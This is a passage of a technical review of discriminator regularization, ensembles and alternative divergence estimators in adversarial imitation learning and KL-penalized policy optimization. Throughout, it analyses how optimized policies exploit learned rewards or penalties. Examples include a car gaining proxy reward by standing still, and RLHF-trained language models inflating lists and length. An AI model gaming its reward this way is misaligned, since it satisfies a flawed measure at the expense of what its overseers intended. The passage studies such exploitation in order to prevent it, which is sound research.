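The gradient penalty wasn't necessary in the on-policy version, which learns only from the current policy's behavior. Policies reached peak performance without it, and did so sooner in two of the harder tasks. The penalty helped in three others, especially with the humanoid. ORPO uses PPO, an on-policy algorithm, so the penalty's weaker effect here is the more relevant result. Blondé and colleagues suspect that the off-policy version's problem comes partly from another network, which predicts future reward from its own earlier predictions and reproduces sharp peaks in the discriminator's reward in its own output.

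They also measured whether the limit held at the states and actions of the trained policy. Their score is 1 where the slope is within the limit and falls toward 0 as the slope exceeds it:

| Where the gradient penalty applied | Slope score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | About 0 |
| Around the expert's or the policy's samples | 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the task |
| On the lines between them, with a weight of 10 | About 1 |

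So a penalty at sampled points controlled the slope where the policy went, at least for policies moving toward the expert. Settings with a higher score also had higher returns. But the score measures the slope of the probability, and a smooth discriminator can still be wrong.

#### How slopes add up over an episode

Blondé and colleagues also derive a limit on the slope of the discounted total reward, which a policy maximizes. They state that if the reward's slope is at most $\delta$, the total's slope is at most $\delta/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2C}$, where $C$ depends on how much the environment and the policy amplify small differences. Their proof assumes that the square of a sum never exceeds the sum of the squares, which is false in general.

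A simple counterexample is an environment whose state $s$ never changes and whose reward is $\delta s$. Then $C$ is 1 and the discounted total reward is $\delta s/(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.99, that total has slope 100δ in $s$, but the formula allows at most 7.1δ. A slope limit that looks strict for a single step may therefore allow large differences over an episode.

### Noise, dropout and weight decay

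Adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs also smooths it. Blondé and colleagues show that, for a squared-error loss, small noise with variance $\sigma^2$ has about the same effect as adding $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ to the loss of a network $f$. This penalty resembles R1 and R2, except that it applies at every training sample.

With large input noise, the discriminator learns the ratio between two blurred distributions. For the two normal distributions with means 5 apart, adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 raises both variances from 1 to 5. The log ratio becomes $x-2.5$, the same logit that a slope limit of 1 produces. Blurring cannot increase a divergence, so input noise also makes the total penalty too low if the discriminator is otherwise exact.

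Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and weight decay also encourage smoothness, but they don't provide a fixed $k$ for the error bound. In the large comparison by Orsini and colleagues, both often matched gradient penalties and spectral normalization. Blondé and colleagues point out that dropout at a rate $r$ multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by $1-r$. At a rate of 0.5, the product of two layers' constants falls to a quarter of its original value, but training can compensate by increasing the weights.

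### Limiting information instead of slope

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limit how much information about a state the discriminator can use. An encoder network turns each state $x$ into a random code $z$, drawn from a normal distribution $E(z\mid x)$, and the discriminator receives only the code. Training enforces

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(E(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big]\le I_c,$$

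where $r$ is a standard normal distribution and $x$ comes equally often from the policy and the expert. An automatically adjusted weight increases the cost of information whenever the average exceeds $I_c$.

Peng and colleagues compared this bottleneck with other limits on a simulated humanoid that had to learn each movement from a single recorded demonstration. The figures are average errors in joint rotation, in radians, over three runs:

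| | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spinkick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| Noise on the inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Noise on the last hidden layer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
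| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck cut GAIL's error by roughly half or more on every movement except running, where GAIL already did well. Peng and colleagues explain that plain noise works less well because the network can learn a representation in which the noise is negligible. The bottleneck prevents this by limiting how much information the representation can carry.

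The same limit would cap a penalty like ORPO's. The left side of the constraint is at least the mutual information between state and code, which measures how much the code reveals about the state. The code can't reveal more than that about which policy the state came from, an amount equal to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two policies' codes. Peng and colleagues set $I_c$ to 0.5, so the discriminator could measure a divergence of at most 0.5 nats, out of a possible 0.69. Two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 reach 0.5 nats when their means are just under 3 apart. The bottleneck would have to hide some of the difference between any policies further apart than that.

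#### Training a new policy against a frozen reward

The closest test of exploitation is a second experiment by Peng and colleagues. They learned a reward from an expert in a maze, froze it, and trained a new policy on it in a mirror image of the maze. The method was AIRL with a discriminator that contains a reusable reward function. The table gives the average true return over five runs:

| | C-shaped maze | S-shaped maze |
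|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 | −0.2 |
| AIRL with gradient penalty | −9.1 | −0.1 |
| AIRL with bottleneck | −10.0 | 74.0 |
| AIRL with both | −9.2 | 156.5 |
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

With both limits, a new policy trained on the frozen reward matched the expert in the harder maze. In the C-shaped maze, the gradient penalty alone did as well as any combination. Peng and colleagues found that the reward plain AIRL learned there sometimes overfitted to the original maze.

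It is unclear whether any policy exploited its frozen reward, because the results include only the true return, and either exploitation or too little guidance makes that low. Peng and colleagues say that AIRL was too unstable in the S-shaped maze to learn a meaningful reward, which suggests a lack of guidance. The bottleneck didn't always help. When they froze ordinary GAIL discriminators and reused them in the C-shaped maze, the average return was −24.6 without the bottleneck and −65.6 with it, although such discriminators aren't designed for reuse.

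### Current practice

Gradient penalties are still common. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) limits its critic with the gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues, which it calls standard. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) requires the reward's slope to be at most 1 and proves how that slope depends on the networks that make up the reward.

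Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DecompGAIL*, found that a slope limit can also do harm. They trained a policy to control simulated road users so that they behaved like those in recorded traffic. An ordinary discriminator looks at a vehicle together with its whole surroundings, and may give a well-driven car a low reward because two of its neighbors have collided. Guo and colleagues split the discriminator into one part that compares the vehicle with the map and another that compares it with each neighbor separately. They then added gradient penalties to both designs and scored the realism of the traffic:

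| Gradient penalty | Ordinary discriminator | Split discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7674 | 0.7889 |
| On lines between samples | 0.7723 | 0.7865 |
| R1 | 0.7776 | 0.7861 |
| R2 | 0.7706 | 0.7840 |

Every penalty improved results with the ordinary discriminator and worsened them with the split one. Guo and colleagues explain that collisions and leaving the road depend on sharp boundaries, which a smooth discriminator can't represent well. Even with the ordinary discriminator, every penalty worsened the off-road score. But the differences are small, and the researchers fixed the penalty's weight at 1 instead of tuning it. Removing misleading inputs helped much more than any penalty. The policy scored 0.7836 before adversarial training, and training with the ordinary discriminator worsened that score with or without a penalty.

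Some recent methods limit the size of the learned reward instead of its slope. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) trains a walking robot on a task reward plus an imitation reward that always lies between 0 and 1, so a large enough task reward can outweigh it.

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) analyzes a penalty on the square of the learned reward, with a share $\omega$ of the penalty applied at the expert's samples and the rest at the policy's. Setting the gradient of its objective to zero gives the best reward at a density ratio of $u$:

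$$\frac{1-u}{\alpha\,[\,\omega+(1-\omega)u\,]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\omega=\tfrac12$, the reward is −1.33/α at a ratio of 5 and −1.92/α at a ratio of 50, and it never falls below −2/α. With $\omega=1$, it is $(1-u)/\alpha$, which has the same form as ORPO's chi-squared penalty and has no lower limit. An engineer who uses this kind of regularizer in a divergence penalty should therefore apply it only at the reference policy's samples, because applying it at the optimized policy's samples as well makes the penalty saturate.

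## Ensembles, pessimistic penalties and estimators without an adversary

Training several discriminators gives some indication of where their estimates are wrong, which limiting a discriminator's slope does not. Networks that start from different random weights tend to give similar estimates where data is plentiful and different ones where they have to extrapolate. An engineer can raise the penalty where the estimates differ, to discourage the policy from visiting states the discriminators may have misjudged. Other methods replace the discriminator with an estimator that doesn't have to be trained in competition with the policy.

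### Combining several discriminators

Suppose an engineer trains $E$ discriminators from different seeds, or on different resamples of the same batch, and obtains logits $\hat d_1,\dots,\hat d_E$. There are two simple ways to combine them cautiously:

$$\hat d_{\text{spread}}=\bar d+\kappa s,\qquad \hat d_{\max}=\max_i\hat d_i.$$

Here $\bar d$ is the mean of the logits, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $\kappa$ sets the weight given to disagreement. With reward models, the cautious choice is the minimum, because the danger is a reward that is too high, but with a penalty it is the maximum. Reusing reward-model code that takes the minimum of five equally noisy logits would underestimate the KL penalty by 1.16 standard deviations on average, even before any policy optimization. If the reference policy is in the numerator of the ratio instead, the minimum is again the cautious choice.

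Recall the car that earns an extra proxy reward of 1.0 by standing on the ramp, where the correct KL penalty is 1.61. The table shows what five discriminators might estimate:

| | Five logits | Mean | Mean plus one standard deviation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One discriminator fooled | 0.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.6, 1.7 | 1.36 | 1.84 | 1.7 |
| All discriminators fooled | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.5 |

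In the first row, a policy trained against the fooled discriminator alone would gain 0.6 by standing still. All three combined penalties exceed 1.0, so the ensemble removes the incentive. In the second row, the policy gains by standing still under every rule. The five discriminators agree closely, so $\kappa$ would have to be above 9 to remove this gain, and a value that high would turn ordinary noise in other states into large penalties.

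Discriminators in an ensemble usually have the same inputs, the same size and much of the same data, so they are likely to share errors. If a network is too small to tell a car in a queue from a car on a clear ramp, training another one with a new seed won't help. A new seed also won't fix errors caused by a clipping limit or a slope limit.

The plain mean is less safe than the first row suggests. If the fooled discriminator's logit were −10 instead of 0.4, the mean logit would be −0.72, and standing still would earn a bonus. Averaging the ratios instead of the logits avoids this, because a ratio can't be negative. The average of the five ratios would still be 3.97, and its logarithm 1.38. ORPO's chi-squared penalty uses ratios, so even a plain average protects well against one fooled discriminator.

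If ORPO takes the maximum over discriminators, one discriminator's large overestimates can also inflate the divisor, which lowers the penalty in every other state. Using the maximum for each state's ratio but the median discriminator's estimate for the divisor would avoid this.

#### How much independence matters

An ensemble also weakens the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally good behaviors and logit errors with a standard deviation of 1, the behavior that looked best had a logit about 3.2 too low. With five discriminators, the shortfall depends on how strongly their errors correlate with one another:

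| Correlation between discriminators | Shortfall, mean of five | Shortfall, maximum of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

At a correlation of 0.9, averaging five discriminators is hardly better than using one, but training them takes just as long as it would at a lower correlation. Training five in sequence, each as thoroughly as Liu and colleagues trained theirs, would add about 25 hours to a traffic run and 150 hours to a glucose run.

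### Discriminator ensembles in imitation learning

There is little evidence on discriminator ensembles, and none of it comes from a policy that also maximizes a separate proxy reward under a disagreement penalty. The clearest example is *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* (Xu and Karamouzas, 2021), which trained a simulated humanoid to copy short recordings of human movement. The policy's reward was the average of 32 discriminators' scores, each clipped to between −1 and 1.

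Xu and Karamouzas varied the number of discriminators on two difficult jumps. With 1 or 8, the policy didn't learn effectively. With 64, the discriminators had trouble detecting small errors in the pose. Xu and Karamouzas explain that a larger ensemble is harder to train, which stops it from overfitting early and giving the policy a uniformly low reward. The ensemble therefore corrected an overestimate of the distance, whereas a policy trained with ORPO would exploit an underestimate.

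The design also limits how much the discriminators can disagree. They share every layer except the last, which keeps the total for all 32 to about 380,000 parameters. But if the shared layers represent two poses identically, each discriminator gives both poses the same score. An ensemble meant to detect exploitation would need separate networks.

Another of their experiments shows that the average score can be informative about unfamiliar behavior. The character switches from one movement to another when the new movement's discriminators give its current pose a high enough score. In 10,000 attempts to switch from a long jump to a run, requiring a score of at least 0.1 made more than 95% of the switches succeed. The jumping policy had not been used to train the run's discriminators or been optimized against them, so it is the kind of comparison group needed to separate exploitation from ordinary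 error.

### Disagreement among imitators

Disagreement-regularized imitation learning, or DRIL, does penalize disagreement, but among policies instead of discriminators. It first trains several policies to copy the expert's recorded actions. The learner then earns a reward for staying where these policies agree. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the reward as

$$\hat r(s,a)=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if }\operatorname{Var}_j\big[\pi_j(a\mid s)\big]\le q\\-1&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

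where $\pi_j$ are the copies and $q$ is a high quantile of the same variance on the expert's data. If $q$ is the 98th percentile, 2% of the expert's own actions receive −1.

*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) uses five copies, each trained on its own resample of the demonstrations for 2,000 epochs. The long training makes them fit the demonstrations closely, but they still extrapolate differently. The copies then stay fixed, so the reward is stable and the learner can't get into a cycle with a changing discriminator.

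However, these formulas reward agreement among the copies, even agreement that an action is wrong. Suppose the five copies give the expert's action probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and all give a wild action a probability of 0. The variance is 0.02 for the expert's action and 0 for the wild one, so the wild action always earns +1, while the expert's earns −1 if $q$ is below 0.02.

The 2026 version has a different weakness. It measures disagreement as $a^\top\Sigma(s)\,a$, where $\Sigma(s)$ is the covariance of the copies' recommended actions and $a$ is the learner's own action, made up of steering and acceleration. The measured disagreement is zero whenever $a$ is zero, so a car that neither steers nor accelerates earns +1 in every state, however much the copies disagree. Continuing to train the learner on the expert's actions would discourage this, because coasting through a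 bend contradicts the demonstrations, but it might not be enough if the learner is also trained on a strong proxy reward.

DRIL also compares actions within a state but doesn't measure how often the learner reaches that state. A policy that stays in a familiar state far longer than the expert does would still receive the full reward.

### Evidence from reward-model ensembles

The closest tested case of pessimism toward an ensemble comes from research on language models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained five much smaller models, most often with 44 million parameters, to predict its preferences, using the same training data but different seeds. In some experiments, they also reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people.

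"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compares three ways of combining the predictions of several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The mean isn't cautious, because one model that greatly overestimates a response can still raise it. When the policy chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, the minimum and the variance penalty kept the true reward from falling as the number of responses grew, but the mean failed to do so when the labels were noisy.

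In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, the cautious rules reduced the decline in true reward but didn't eliminate it. Adding an exact KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the decline with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, this took a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance significantly. The ensemble thus allowed a much weaker penalty, but because that penalty was exact, the policy had no estimator of it to exploit.

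#### Errors that every model shares

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They built 25 reward models for each task and model size by pretraining five language models and fine-tuning each with five seeds. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

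This diversity helped on a summarization task, where the researchers selected the best of several summaries and had a larger reward model compare it with one from the original policy. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons on average. Those selected by an ensemble won 87.3% when its members differed only in fine-tuning seed and 90% when they differed in pretraining.

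Even in the more diverse ensemble, the models shared errors that reinforcement learning exploited. Lists made up about 8% of the responses in an assistant's training data but roughly 50% of its responses after optimization. Summaries became twice as long in one task. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalize.

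Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but understate it far from the training data. DRIL may have this weakness because it relies on ensemble disagreement in unfamiliar states. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. As an ensemble grows, the optimized policy approaches the one that maximizes the models' average reward. If that average is biased, adding more models with the same bias doesn't help.

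#### What carries over to discriminators

These reward models were frozen, but discriminators are retrained, which should correct the shared errors that more data can fix. An ensemble of discriminators would then mainly help with errors that last for several iterations but differ between networks.

ORPO's discriminators start from random weights, so a new seed changes the whole network, as separate pretraining does. Discriminators made from copies of one language model would resemble the less diverse ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues.

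Discriminators trained only to score the teacher's response above the student's have an additional problem, because adding 5 to both scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss. Two discriminators could therefore differ by 5 while ranking the responses the same way, and taking the maximum of their scores would be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this in their reward models by adding a small penalty that keeps each pair of scores centered on zero. ORPO's logistic loss already determines the level of the logit.

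Ensembles of language models also need extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that this is true even when each model has only a small set of its own weights, and explores ways to measure uncertainty with a single model.

#### A direct comparison with ORPO

Liu and colleagues included a reward-model ensemble in their language-model experiment:

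| | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −0.29 | 15.97 |
| Reward-model ensemble | −0.17 | 16.12 |
| Max-min | −0.21 | 16.32 |
| ORPO | −0.23 | 16.51 |

The ensemble produced the largest gain in proxy reward and the smallest gain in true reward. One would expect this pattern if its policy had exploited the reward models more than the other policies did, although the differences are small.

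In this experiment, however, the ensemble averaged five reward models that shared the same pretrained network and differed only in their seeds, so the experiment didn't test pessimism. Coste and colleagues found averaging too weak with noisy labels. ORPO computed its penalty from the two language models' exact probabilities, without a discriminator. The result therefore supports an exact divergence penalty over an averaged reward ensemble, but it doesn't show how either would compare with a learned penalty.

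### Kernel and transport distances

Some distances between two batches of samples don't require a trained network at all. One is the maximum mean discrepancy, which Wiliński and colleagues used to detect drift that their discriminator had missed. It relies on a kernel $k$, a fixed formula for how similar two states are:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

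where $x$ and $x'$ come from the optimized policy and $y$ and $y'$ from the reference. As a penalty, it makes a state expensive if the state resembles the policy's own samples more than the reference's. There is no network to undertrain, and the estimate is up to date for every new batch.

The Wasserstein (optimal-transport) distance can also be estimated without a critic, by matching each sample from one policy with a sample from the other so that the total distance between the pairs is as small as possible. This removes the critic's training error, but matching large batches takes a lot of computation.

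The next table compares these distances for two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The kernel is $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$:

| Distance between the means | KL | Squared kernel discrepancy | Transport distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 1.14 | 5 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.15 | 10 |

The kernel discrepancy saturates because two states more than a few units apart have a similarity of almost zero, and moving them further apart can't lower it. A kernel ten times as wide would still distinguish distances of 5 and 10, but its discrepancy at a distance of 1 would be only 0.01.

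A kernel penalty is also weak against rare visits. Suppose the policy spends 1% of its time at one distant point that the reference never visits. The true chi-squared divergence is infinite, but the squared kernel discrepancy is about 0.00016. With a weight of 1, each visit is penalized by about 0.03, so a proxy reward of 1 easily outweighs the penalty. The policy would visit more often until it spent about a third of its time there. It drifts a long way from the reference even though the discrepancy is estimated correctly, so this isn't estimator exploitation as defined earlier.

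The transport distance handles this case better because it penalizes each visit by its distance from the reference's states, however rare the visits are. But like a slope limit, it depends on the units of the inputs. If a car on a clear ramp is only 0.1 away from a car in a queue, the penalty for moving from one to the other is 0.1, even if the reference never does it. A policy can therefore exploit any important difference that is small under the chosen distance.

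### Novelty scores from random networks

Random network distillation measures how familiar a state is. It trains a network on the reference data to predict the output of a second network, whose random weights stay fixed. The prediction error should be small for familiar states and large for unfamiliar ones. If the predictor is trained only on reference data and then frozen, its error can serve as a fixed penalty function, with no discriminator trained against the policy.

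*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* contrasts its method with a 2019 detector that learned offline in this way. Its predictor also trains on the policy's behavior, adversarially, and the reward is $e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the prediction error. Retraining can therefore correct the predictor on states it wrongly treats as familiar, but this reintroduces an adversary. The reward also never falls below zero, so it has the weakness of any bounded penalty.

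A frozen detector has no such correction, so if the second network happens to predict well in a state the reference never visits, the policy can stay there for the rest of training without being penalized.

Even a perfect novelty score doesn't measure how often the policy visits a state. If the reference car stands still 10% of the time and the optimized car always stands still, the true KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. But the novelty score is close to zero, because standing still is familiar from the reference car's behavior.

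Replacing the novelty score with the reference's exact probabilities doesn't solve this. Suppose the penalty for each state is $-\log\mu_{\text{ref}}$. A car that always moves has an average penalty of 0.11, while a car that matches the reference has an average penalty of 0.33. The penalty therefore favors always being in the reference's most common state over matching the reference. The KL divergence avoids this error because it also includes the optimized policy's own probabilities. These change during training, so an estimator that never sees the policy's data can't estimate them.

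### Flow-matching and diffusion models

A generative model of the demonstrations might recognize expert behavior better than a small classifier. Flow matching trains a network to move random noise toward the data along a smooth path by predicting the direction and speed of movement at each point. *FM-IRL* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's prediction error for a state-action pair as a measure of how far the pair is from the demonstrations.

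Their network has two settings, one for the expert's data and one for the policy's. Let $\ell_E$ and $\ell_\pi$ be the errors under these settings. The probability that a pair came from the expert is

$$D=\frac{e^{-\ell_E}}{e^{-\ell_E}+e^{-\ell_\pi}},$$

and the reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $\ell_\pi-\ell_E$. The reward is therefore the logit of a discriminator with an unusual design. It still trains on both the expert's and the policy's behavior, so the adversary remains. The design was partly inspired by an earlier method that uses a diffusion model.

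The richer model may remove errors caused by a discriminator too simple to represent the expert's behavior, but it can also introduce new ones. Wan and colleagues warn that its flexibility makes it prone to overfit the demonstrations and give misleading rewards in unfamiliar states. To counter this, they have the model generate expert-like pairs of states and actions, and penalize the policy for choosing different actions in those states. This second restraint applies in states the expert would visit, so it does little to constrain the policy in states that only the policy visits.

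Their later method, *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), moves the second restraint to the states the policy visits. In those states, the flow-matching model generates actions for the policy to imitate. The method outperformed the others tested on six simulated robot tasks. Neither the learned reward nor the action targets did comparably well alone, which suggests that the learned reward needed another restraint. However, the action targets come from the same model as the reward, so both can be wrong at once in an unfamiliar state. Wan, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the learned reward may extrapolate poorly when the policy drifts far from the demonstrations.

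The 2026 method also divides both errors by a temperature of 0.1. In the formula as printed, this pushes $D$ closer to 0 or 1, although the paper presents it as a way to keep $D$ from getting too close to them. If the two errors differ by 1, $D$ is 0.73 without the temperature and 0.99995 with it. Only a temperature above 1 would move $D$ away from 0 and 1.

Both papers print a discriminator loss that can't estimate a density ratio either. The loss to be minimized is $\log(1-D)$ on the expert's data plus $\log D$ on the policy's, which has no minimum because it falls without limit as $D$ approaches 0 or 1. This is probably a misprint, since both papers give the usual loss in their background sections. Using the flow-matching logit as a divergence penalty would require the usual loss.
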